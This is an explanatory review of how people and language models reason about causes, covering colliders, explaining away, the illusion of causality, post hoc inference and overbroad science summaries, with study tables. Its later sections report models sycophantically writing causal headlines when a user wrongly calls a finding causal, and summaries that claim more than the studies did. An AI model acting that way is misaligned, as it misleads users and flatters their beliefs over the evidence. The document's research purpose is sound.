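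Suppose that burnt toast and a bonfire each have a probability of 0.5, the leak is 0.3, and both causal strengths are 0.6. The kitchen smells of smoke and there is no bonfire. The smell has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 if the toast burned and 0.3 if it did not. Since the toast was equally likely to have burned or not, the probability that it burned is now 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.3), or 0.71.

Now suppose that there is a bonfire. The smell has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.888 if the toast also burned and 0.72 if it did not. The probability that the toast burned is 0.888 / (0.888 + 0.72), or 0.55. The bonfire already accounts for the smell, so there is less reason to suspect the toast. This drop in belief is called explaining away:

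explaining away = P(C1=1 | E=1, C2=0) − P(C1=1 | E=1, C2=1)

The table compares this reasoner with three others who make different assumptions. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Leak | Causal strength | Belief in toast, no bonfire | Belief in toast, bonfire | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
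| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Removing the leak makes more difference here than strengthening the causes. A reasoner with no leak assumes that burnt toast and bonfires are the only possible causes, so after ruling out a bonfire, it would be certain that the cause was burnt toast and would not check for overheated wiring.

Weak explaining away is therefore sometimes correct. With a causal strength of 0.6 and a leak of 0.4, a drop of only 0.11 would be exactly right. Researchers need to know how large a leak the reasoner assumes before they can call a small drop a bias.

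Another test does not depend on the leak. If nobody has said whether the kitchen smells, learning about the bonfire should not change the probability that the toast burned, because the two causes are independent. A reasoner who does change it commits a Markov violation, named after the rule about independence in causal networks:

Markov violation = | P(C1=1 | C2=1) − P(C1=1 | C2=0) |

The correct value is 0 whatever the leak and causal strengths are.

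### What the students did

Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published the human baseline in 2017. They taught 48 undergraduates about colliders in sociology, economics and the weather. In one example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, and a sentence explains how each cause works. The students answered 11 kinds of question on a scale from 0 to 100. Some were about the effect given its causes, and others were about one cause given the other cause, the effect, or both.

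Rehder and Waldmann gave no figures for the leak, the causal strengths or the frequency of the causes, so most of the questions have no single correct number as an answer. The answers can still be more or less consistent with one another.

The students sensibly rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. They explained away, but only by about 0.1. They also committed Markov violations, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present.

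The students may have drawn on what they knew about the world, since large cities may well be less religious than villages. Rehder and Waldmann guarded against this by varying the direction of the variables, so that some students learned that high urbanisation causes low mobility. They found no significant effect of direction or subject area. Students could still suspect, whatever the variables, that two causes of one effect share a common cause, which would make a link between them reasonable. The instructions were meant to rule this out.

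Zachary Davis and Rehder explain both patterns differently, with a model they call the mutation sampler. In it, a reasoner imagines possible states of the system, starting with everything present or everything absent and changing one thing at a time. With unlimited steps, the reasoner would reach the right probabilities, but after only a few, too many of the imagined states have both causes present or both absent. The causes then seem linked, and finding one does too little to explain away the other. The mutation sampler can explain both the students' weak explaining away and their Markov violations, whereas a large leak can explain only the first.

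### Four early models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave the students' questions to four models at temperature 0. Like the students, every model rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. The models differed on the questions that reveal the two biases.

| Respondent | Explaining away | Effect of one cause on belief in the other, when the effect is unknown |
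|---|---|---|
| Students | Weak | Raises it |
| GPT-4o | Strongest | Lowers it slightly |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stronger than the students' | Changes it least |
| Gemini-Pro | None | Raises it more than in the students |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Raises it more than in the students |

With the effect present, Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, which is the reverse of explaining away. Their errors were in the same direction as the students' but larger. GPT-4o and Claude were closer to the norm than the students. The mutation sampler improved the fit to the models' answers considerably for Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5, slightly for Claude, and not at all for GPT-4o.

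The models also seemed to use more knowledge of the subject matter than the students did. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal network to the answers, the two causes differed in strength by an average of 0.12 for the students but by at least 0.45 for each model. (These strengths come from a different formula and can exceed 1.) A model that gives more weight to urbanisation than to religion is no longer answering only from the causal system in the prompt, though it is not necessarily reasoning badly.

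### The larger comparisons

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) repeated the comparison with many more models and fitted the leaky noisy-OR to the answers. Of 30 models (some GPT-5 models were counted separately under several settings), 27 explained away, and 24 did so more than people, whose score was 0.09. Eight committed Markov violations when they answered directly, without written reasoning.

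The models that explained away strongly and had no Markov violations had fitted leaks between 0 and 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Their answers fit the assumption that little or nothing besides the mentioned causes could produce the effect. Models that had Markov violations or weak explaining away had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and causal strengths between 0.25 and 0.82.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), the largest study, covers more than 20 models and reaches the same conclusion. The models typically explained away much more than the students did, and most had Markov violations close to 0. Only a minority linked the two causes as people do.

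A model can lack both human biases and still give answers that correlate closely with human ones. In the 2026 study, the best rank correlations between human and model answers were about 0.85. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so it can be high even when a model lowers its estimate of a cause's likelihood by 0.5 where people lower theirs by 0.1.

### Too little room for other causes

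Dettki and colleagues use one number to summarise how far a reasoner relies on the stated causes:

background-adjusted causal strength = average of m1 and m2 − b

The measure runs from −1 to 1. In the kitchen example, it is 0.3 for the reasoner with a leak of 0.3 and causal strengths of 0.6, and 0.95 for the reasoner with no leak and causal strengths of 0.95. A high value means the reasoner treats the stated causes as nearly sufficient and expects the effect to be rare without them.

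Most models scored higher than the students in the 2026 study. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1. A smaller group scored below the students when answering directly, because they treated the stated causes as weak and rated the effect as likely without them.

Most models lack the two human biases, weak explaining away and Markov violations, but they allow less than people do for causes that nobody mentioned. These findings are related, because a reasoner who assumes that unmentioned causes rarely produce the effect should explain away strongly. The models' strong explaining away is consistent with their assumptions, but it does not show that those assumptions are better than the students'. The models' low rate of Markov violations is clearer evidence of good reasoning, because avoiding these violations is correct however likely unmentioned causes are to produce the effect.

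The gap between the students and the models in background-adjusted causal strength may be smaller than it looks. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. Dettki and colleagues note in the four-model study that the starting position may have kept the students' answers near the middle. Suppose a person assumes no leak and causal strengths of 0.95, but moves the slider only 80% of the way to each intended answer. The answer for the effect with neither cause would be 10 instead of 0, and the answer with one cause would be 86 instead of 95. These answers imply a leak of 0.10 and a strength of about 0.84, so the background-adjusted strength would fall from 0.95 to 0.74. The person's explaining away would fall only from 0.49 to 0.39, so the slider is unlikely to account for the students' explaining away of 0.1.

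The students' fitted leak may also include some associative thinking, as well as a real allowance for other causes. The noisy-OR model assumes that the two causes are independent, so it cannot reproduce a Markov violation. If students explained away weakly because they linked the causes in their minds, the model could match their answers only by raising the leak or lowering the causal strengths. The probability they give for the effect when both causes are absent is a cleaner measure, because the formula then reduces to the leak, b.

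### Did the prompt rule out other causes?

One defence of the models is that the prompt invites them to assume no leak, because it describes a small world with only two causes. Pupils are likewise expected to solve a school mathematics problem without considering unmentioned possibilities, such as a train breaking down. Khemlani and colleagues stated in their spell problems that nothing else was known to cause the symptoms. Dettki and colleagues did not specify whether other causes existed, and they acknowledge that people and models may have interpreted this omission differently.

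This reply is a good reason not to call the small leak a bias. When no leak is stated, there is no norm for the models to violate, so a small leak is only a different assumption. Dettki also points out that a small leak is not always best, since some tasks require allowing for unobserved causes.

The assumption could still do harm outside the laboratory. A doctor might tell a model that two diseases cause a certain symptom and that tests have ruled out one of them. A model that assumes the symptom has no other causes would be certain that the patient has the remaining disease, although the patient might have a third that the doctor did not mention.

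Researchers could test whether the wording is responsible by stating the leak in the prompt. In one version of the kitchen problem, nothing except toast and bonfires could cause the smell. In another, the kitchen would smell of smoke on 30% of evenings with neither burnt toast nor a bonfire. With causal strengths of 0.6, the probability that the toast burned, given the smell and no bonfire, is 100% in the first version and 71% in the second. A model that answered both correctly would have no bias against unmentioned causes, whatever it assumed when the prompt didn't specify the leak. One that answered close to 100% both times would be ignoring the stated leak.

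### Meaningless names and irrelevant text

The 2026 study also tested whether the models' reasoning held up when the prompt changed. The abstract version replaced words such as "urbanisation" with strings of ten random characters, so the models could not rely on knowledge of the subject. The overloaded version added irrelevant sentences, either mock-Latin filler or material from another subject. A weather problem might include a sentence about sociology. Each model answered the original and abstract problems with and without the added text, both directly and with chain-of-thought, for a total of eight conditions.

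Irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though they remained less common than in people. The fitted causal networks also described the models' answers less well, especially when the names were meaningless too. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight conditions, while smaller and older models were more affected. There is no human baseline for the abstract or overloaded versions, and the irrelevant text might have distracted the students too if they had seen it.

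Chain-of-thought mostly helped the weaker models. It largely restored explaining away in the overloaded prompts and made answers more consistent. Dettki and colleagues tested consistency by fitting the causal network to ten kinds of question and predicting the answers to the eleventh. Models that had scored below the students on background-adjusted causal strength rose to about the human level or slightly above it.

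Models that already reasoned well gained little from chain-of-thought, and some got slightly worse. In the 2025 noisy-OR study, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with people by about 0.5, to 0.845, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was already about 0.85 without it. Chain-of-thought produced explaining away in Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which had shown none, but slightly reduced it in GPT-4o and o3-mini. It reduced Markov violations in most of the models that had them but increased them in others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chain-of-thought therefore did not consistently make models more or less like people in these experiments.

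### Common causes in data

The collider problems state the causal structure in advance. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models data instead and asked what caused what. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, contains 75 datasets and 75 questions covering 15 kinds of statistical trap. One of these is Simpson's paradox, in which a common cause makes a treatment look helpful when it is harmful. Here is an invented example, showing how many patients recovered:

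| Patients | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Old | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both age groups, but patients who took it recovered more often overall. Young patients were more likely both to take the drug and to recover, which makes age a common cause, or confounder.

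The benchmark puts Simpson's paradox in the same category as Berkson's paradox, which comes from a collider. If either of two unrelated diseases can put a person in hospital, patients there who don't have the first disease are more likely to have the second, since something must have caused their admission. This is explaining away as it appears in data, and someone who overlooks how the patients were selected may think that one disease protects against the other.

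Ten models answered in two ways, either reading the raw data directly or first writing a program to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. In a sample of 150, its grades differed from human statisticians' grades by an average of 11% of the available marks. The table gives the average score for the category containing these two paradoxes, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Direct answer | With a program |
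|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek chat | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 47 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 8 |

Writing a program helped the stronger models, especially GPT-4.1, but hurt the three smallest, whose programs often failed. Much of the poor performance on direct answers may therefore come from the difficulty of reading hundreds of rows of data rather than from overlooking a common cause.

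Models did much worse when the question gave no hint about what to look for. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all 15 kinds of trap, o4-mini's score with a program fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest, and GPT-4.1's fell from 58% to 20%. Part of the drop may reflect less complete answers, since the easiest Simpson's paradox question also asks for adjusted rates and confidence intervals and the hardest does not.

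These scores do not show whether models do worse than people, because Du and colleagues report no human baseline. The models also date from early 2025 or before. In the Simpson's paradox problems, the confounder is a column in the data, so a model can find it by checking the columns. Du and colleagues leave unrecorded confounders for future work. An example is hot weather when a table lists only ice cream sales and drownings.

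Models could also ignore the data in favour of a suggestive name. Du and colleagues constructed data in which a drink was either good or bad for health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of data and name.

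In another test, Du and colleagues asked models whether real data on research grants in the Netherlands showed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly. Some attributed the difference in raw success rates to gender, while others suggested Simpson's paradox, which would require women to have applied more often in the more competitive disciplines. Women had not done so, and no discipline showed statistical evidence of bias. The models that suggested the paradox proposed a common cause without checking whether the data supported it.

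## Claiming a cause without evidence for one

In Simpson's paradox, two groups really do differ, but a careless reader explains the difference wrongly. People also claim causes when the groups do not differ. For example, a man takes a pill, gets over his cold and recommends the pill to his friends, although colds clear up just as often without it.

Overconfident causal attribution means claiming that one thing causes another with more certainty than the evidence supports. It differs from ordinary overconfidence about facts, such as feeling 95% sure of every answer in a geography quiz but getting only 70% of them right. The man with the cold may know exactly how many people recover with and without the pill and still draw a conclusion that those figures don't support. Ordinary overconfidence could also make him too sure that a pill does nothing, whereas this bias only leads people to claim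 an effect.

### Data that show no effect

Suppose that 100 patients have the same illness and 60 of them take a pill.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 24 (a) | 36 (b) |
| Did not take it | 16 (c) | 24 (d) |

Psychologists measure the relation between a possible cause and an outcome with ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause) = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

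Here ΔP = 24/60 − 16/40 = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. This is a null contingency, in which the outcome is equally frequent with and without the supposed cause. A positive ΔP suggests that the cause produces the outcome, and a negative ΔP suggests that the cause prevents it. The table is easy to misread because 24 patients recovered with the pill and 16 without it, but the difference is only due to more patients taking the pill.

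The pill could still work even if ΔP is 0. If the sickest patients took it, an equal recovery rate would suggest that it helped. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes an experiment with similar data in which participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness, which let them keep believing in the medicine. Nothing in the data supported this assumption, although their conclusion followed from it.

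The best single estimate of the effect is still zero, but that estimate is also subject to chance. With groups of 60 and 40, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 20 points in either direction.

### How people judge such data

In a contingency judgment task, participants typically see 20 to 100 cases, one at a time. Each case shows whether the possible cause was present and whether the outcome occurred. Participants then rate how effective the cause is. People are good at detecting real relationships in this way, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, but their ratings tend to be positive even when ΔP is 0. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality.

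Frequent outcomes and frequent causes both strengthen the illusion. Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and colleagues, who have done much of the research, connect it with belief in quack medicine. Homeopathic pills are easy to buy, so people take them often, and headaches usually go away by themselves, so people often see a headache go away after taking a pill. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports that the effect of frequent outcomes appeared even when participants saw one case a day for 24 days, and even when the cause made the outcome less likely. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* notes that people who show the illusion more strongly in these tasks are more likely to hold superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs.

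Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, tested how much of the illusion comes from the rating scale. They avoided medicine because a story about a new drug may lead people to expect a benefit. Participants instead watched a machine that sometimes gave a man an electric shock and had a light that was sometimes on. The shock was always equally likely with the light on or off (ΔP = 0). Half of the participants rated the light's effect on a one-sided scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock). The others used a two-sided scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100, with "no effect" in the middle.

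| How often the light was on, and how often a shock occurred | Trials with both, out of 32 | Average rating, one-sided scale | Average rating, two-sided scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% each | 18 | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% each | 8 | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The one-sided scale made the illusion look much larger. It gives people no way to say that the light prevents shocks, it puts the correct answer at an extreme that many people avoid, and random answers on it average 50. The two-sided scale has none of these problems, but the average rating on it was still well above 0.

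Participants also estimated how many shocks there would be in 100 trials with the light on and in 100 with it off. When both the light and the shocks were frequent, they estimated about 45 shocks with the light off instead of 75, perhaps because they had seen only eight such trials. When each event occurred half the time, their estimates were nearly right (53 and 47, where both should have been 50), yet the illusion remained. Ordinary overconfidence about facts therefore cannot explain these participants' ratings. Ng and colleagues conclude that people can learn both rates and still fail to combine them into a sound causal judgment.

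### The same task for language models

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) turned the contingency task into text. They wrote 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses and generated ten sets of patient records for each pair, which gave 1,000 null scenarios of 20 to 100 patients. Some pairs had invented names, and others had placeholders such as "medicine A" and "illness B". The rest came from alternative medicine, such as acupuncture for back pain, or established medicine, such as paracetamol for fever.

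The prompt cast the model as a doctor or a medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was. The model had to answer with only a number, on a scale where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 "quite effective" and 100 "totally effective".

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up under the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They gave each scenario to the same three models ten times at temperature 1. The last column below shows how often each model gave the correct answer of 0.

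| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 75 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

All three models usually reported an effect that the records did not show. In the 2024 study, each model got each question once, at its default settings. The means there were within about three points of these, but Claude answered 0 in 12.1% of scenarios and Gemini in 28.5%.

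Carro and colleagues gave each model the same scenario ten times but don't report how much the ten answers differed, so readers can't tell how consistent the models were. Averages can be stable even when individual answers jump between 0 and 50. The paper reports similar results at temperature 0, but for all three models the means, medians and standard deviations match those at temperature 1 to two decimal places. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one table is probably an accidental copy of the other.

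This task had no matched human baseline either. Carro and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2024 paper that the bias was "significantly higher" in this task than in their headline task, where they had human figures for comparison. This does not show that the models were more biased than people. The most comparable human figures are 56.8 and 43.0, from Ng and colleagues on the one-sided scale. GPT-4o-mini's mean is above both and the other two models' means are below both, but the tasks differed, since people saw a light and a shock one trial at a time, while the models read a list of patients.

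The order of the list may have affected the results. In the one scenario that the 2025 paper prints in full, the first 13 patients all take the medicine and recover, and the 13 who take it without recovering come last. Half of the 26 patients who take the medicine recover, as do half of the 6 who don't. People in contingency experiments normally see the cases in random order. Carro and colleagues suggest that early successes might raise a model's rating, which is a good reason to shuffle the records.

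### Could a model have good reason to answer above zero?

Medical knowledge could justify a high rating for a real drug, but it does not seem to explain the models' high ratings. A doctor who saw a few dozen records suggesting that paracetamol does not reduce fever would be right to go on believing that it does. If the models had relied on this kind of knowledge, their ratings should have fallen for invented medicines. Carro and colleagues found no such fall, and if anything the invented and placeholder medicines scored slightly higher. A model could still have a general expectation that a drug on trial will help, and the prompt encourages this with its claim that the medicine can "potentially" resolve the crisis immediately.

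Some allowance for chance is also reasonable. Suppose a reasoner is certain the pill does no harm and has no other view about how well it works. After seeing the 100 patients in the first table, its average estimate of the benefit should be about 8 percentage points. If each group had only ten patients and four recovered in each, the estimate should be about 16 points. So if the scale means extra recoveries per 100 patients, small positive answers are defensible, particularly for the shortest lists, but an answer of 75 is not.

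The scale is a more serious problem. It was one-sided, and its midpoint meant "quite effective" instead of "uncertain". Claude and Gemini both had a median answer of exactly 50, which a respondent with no idea might also choose. Switching to the two-sided scale lowered people's average answer by 17.5 points in one experiment and 26 in the other. An equal drop would put GPT-4o-mini between 50 and 58 and Gemini between 7 and 16. Nobody knows whether models respond to the scale as people do, but the calculation suggests that GPT-4o-mini's result is much harder to attribute to the scale than Gemini's.

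The models may also have been unable to count the records. Calculating ΔP for 100 patients requires four totals and two divisions, and the prompt allowed no written working. A model that could not do this in one step might have given a typical rating for a medicine instead. Its error would then reflect insensitivity to the data rather than a tendency to see causes in null data.

A model may give a plainly wrong answer even when it has the relevant information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe accepted the causal direction that the evidence supported, even without causal verbs in the prompt, and rejected false statements that "a causes b". The model's own yes-or-no answers often did not match the probe's results. The finding concerns the source of the error,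 not its consequences for users, who see only the answer.

A fairer test would include real effects as well as null data. These invented results show why:

| Respondent | Rating when ΔP = 0 | Rating when ΔP = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees causes in null data | 40 | 70 |
| Ignores the data | 75 | 75 |
| Judges correctly | 0 | 50 |

If the test uses only null data, the respondent that ignores the records looks the most biased of the three. The test should also use a two-sided scale and ask for both recovery rates, as Ng and colleagues did. A model that gave both rates as 40% and still called the pill effective would show the same illusion as people. Carro and colleagues recommend adding positive and negative contingencies, other answer formats and chain-of-thought. The three models they tested date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, especially those that count the patients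 before they answer.

### After it, therefore because of it

The post hoc fallacy is concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first. Its full Latin name, *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, means "after this, therefore because of this". Order in time mainly helps rule causes out. Lung cancer cannot have caused the smoking that came before it, but the order alone doesn't show that smoking caused the cancer, because thousands of harmless things also happen before anyone gets lung cancer.

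Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied this in Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. They wanted to know whether models could work out new causal relations or only repeat those they had read, so they used 100 fictional events with names such as "event40". The experiment had three steps:

1. A program created a hidden system in which some events caused others.
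2. The researchers trained the model on 36,000 short texts about the events, such as "event40 happened before event28".
3. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to three possibilities for a pair of events: the first caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither caused the other.

The first result was that the smallest model (7 billion parameters) inferred cause from which event was named first and ignored the words "before" and "after". When the training texts always mentioned the earlier event first, the model concluded that it caused the later one in 93% of cases if the test sentence kept the same word order, but in only 2% if the sentence reversed it. When the texts always mentioned the later event first, as in "event28 followed event40", the pattern flipped. Inferring cause from word order often works in ordinary writing. For 40 familiar causal relations, such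 as smoking and cancer, Joshi and colleagues found that the cause came first in 61% of the passages that mentioned both close together.

Including even 10% of sentences in the opposite order greatly reduced the models' reliance on word order and exposed the post hoc fallacy. Models of all three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, now inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more than a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. The larger models did this more often.

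One in three is too low a baseline, however, because a reasoner who knows that the later event cannot be the cause would guess between the two remaining options and choose "the earlier event caused the later one" half the time. A version with only two options, that the earlier event caused the later one or that it did not, provides better evidence. In that version, the smallest model chose causation 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither version offered "there is no way to tell", which is the right answer when the order of events is the only information available.

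Joshi and colleagues corrected the error by further training the model on explicit statements that some events caused others and that some did not. For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than causation. In these test pairs, though, the earlier event was a cause in the hidden system. The model had learned that coming first is not enough to make an event a cause, but it had not become any better at identifying causes.

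Evidence about later models is indirect. In 2024, Carro and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 superstitions, including the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt contained two testimonies from believers. In the mirror prompt, one testimony described bad luck that had started before the mirror broke, and the other suggested a more ordinary cause. The models rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The researchers treat any rating above 0 as a causal illusion. The average ratings were 57 for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

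That is a mistake, because the correct answer to the question is P(outcome | cause), not ΔP. If 30% of people have a run of bad luck whether or not they break a mirror, then 30 is the right answer for someone who has broken one. To measure the illusion, the researchers would also have to ask how likely bad luck is for someone who hasn't broken a mirror, and subtract that from the first answer.

Newer models may still use the word-order shortcut. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-6-Luna, about the order of events in stories. All four were less accurate when the later event came first in the story, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. In three of the models, about three quarters of the wrong answers on such pairs followed the order of telling. But the effect was not significant in any model once the analysis controlled for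 the distance between the sentences and the kind of time relation. The study tested judgments of time, not cause.

*CLEAR-3K* (2025), which tested whether models could tell if one statement explained another, also found that larger models can do worse. They were better at recognising valid explanations, but more likely to accept invalid ones when the two statements had similar meanings. The false claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe seems likely to cause this error.

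Models sometimes blame a problem on an event that happened after it began. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose failures in cloud computing, has a separate category for such errors. In its example, a model blames a backup that began at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15. A model that makes this mistake ignores the order of events, so it is not following the post hoc rule.

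### Headlines that turn a link into a cause

A rating scale can create an apparent bias, so it helps to look at what models write freely. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), Carro, Mester and colleagues had models write headlines for 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of American patents. The larger 2024 study used 1,000 abstracts from the same website. In one version the model played a journalist, and in the other a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website. Human raters classified each headline. The table gives the percentage that claimed a cause, including hedged claims with words such as "may".

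| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 12.9 |

For comparison, Carro and colleagues cite a study by Bei Yu and colleagues in which 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause. Claude's rates are below that figure and the other models' are above it. The comparison is loose, because the people were writing about real research, where a causal claim is plausible and a press office can gain from making one, while the models were writing about nonsense. The prompt also asked for something "catchy", so "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast" may be a joke rather than a serious causal claim.

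Stating in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation did not reliably help. In the journalist version, 86% of Claude's headlines were purely correlational with this warning, compared with 72% when the abstract contained causal wording. But GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly more causal headlines with the warning than with the causal wording.

In the UFO study, the researchers also tried a prompt in which the user wrongly described the finding as causal. All three models then wrote causal headlines more often, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose the most. An apparent causal illusion can therefore be partly sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's stated belief. Claude still made fewer causal claims under this prompt than the other two models made without it.

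### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made a matched comparison between models and human writers in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original. A summary counted as generalised if it dropped the limits on who the result applied to, changed a past result into a present-tense truth, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

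This measures how broad a claim is, not whether it is causal, but changing a claim's tense can easily make it causal too. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

For 100 of the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalised conclusions. The odds that a model's summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would have.

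The experts were writing for other experts, which probably made them careful, and a university press office might have done worse. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true. A present-tense statement about a well-established treatment can be sound, even if it goes beyond the summary someone asked for.

Newer models generally did worse. The next table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion, first when models were simply asked for a summary and then when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

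| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 51 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training, but they did not test this. They ran their last tests in March 2025, and ChatGPT-4.5 had already broken the upward trend in generalised conclusions, so the results may not apply to current models.

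A study of causal claims would need a different scoring method. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) offers one for cases where the data show only a correlation. An answer counts as cautious if it says the evidence does not establish a cause, names a specific obstacle, such as the lack of a control group, and proposes a further test. Researchers could give the same correlational abstracts to science writers and current models, ask both for a paragraph instead of a catchy headline, and count how often each presents the link as a cause.

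## What instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning change

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models write overly broad summaries because raters liked them. To test an idea like this, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after raters influenced it. Later training could affect a bias in four ways:

- It could create a bias that the pretrained model did not have.
- It could reveal a bias that the pretrained model had but rarely showed, because it rarely answered questions.
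- It could weaken a bias.
- It could replace one bias with another, so that a model that used to favour simple explanations comes to favour elaborate ones.

When a pretrained model scores near zero on a test for a bias and the instruction-tuned model scores high, we can't tell from these scores alone whether tuning created the bias or revealed one the pretrained model already had.

### Getting an answer from a pretrained model

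Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that pretrained models kept asking questions instead of answering, so they gave these models a fixed set of answers and compared the probabilities of each. This causes a new difficulty, because a model may favour "Option 2" after the word "Answer:" whatever the question was. They corrected for that habit with

score = P(answer, given the question) / P(answer, given only the word "Answer:").

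Suppose a model gives Option 1 a probability of 30% and Option 2 a probability of 60% after the question. After "Answer:" alone, it gives them 20% and 60%. The raw probabilities after the question favour Option 2. Dividing them by the probabilities after "Answer:" gives corrected scores of 1.5 for Option 1 and 1 for Option 2, which favour Option 1 because the question raised its probability and left Option 2's unchanged.

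Even after this correction, a score near zero is hard to interpret. Researchers usually measure a bias as the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a question. A perfect reasoner scores zero, but so does a model that understands neither version and gives the same answer to both.

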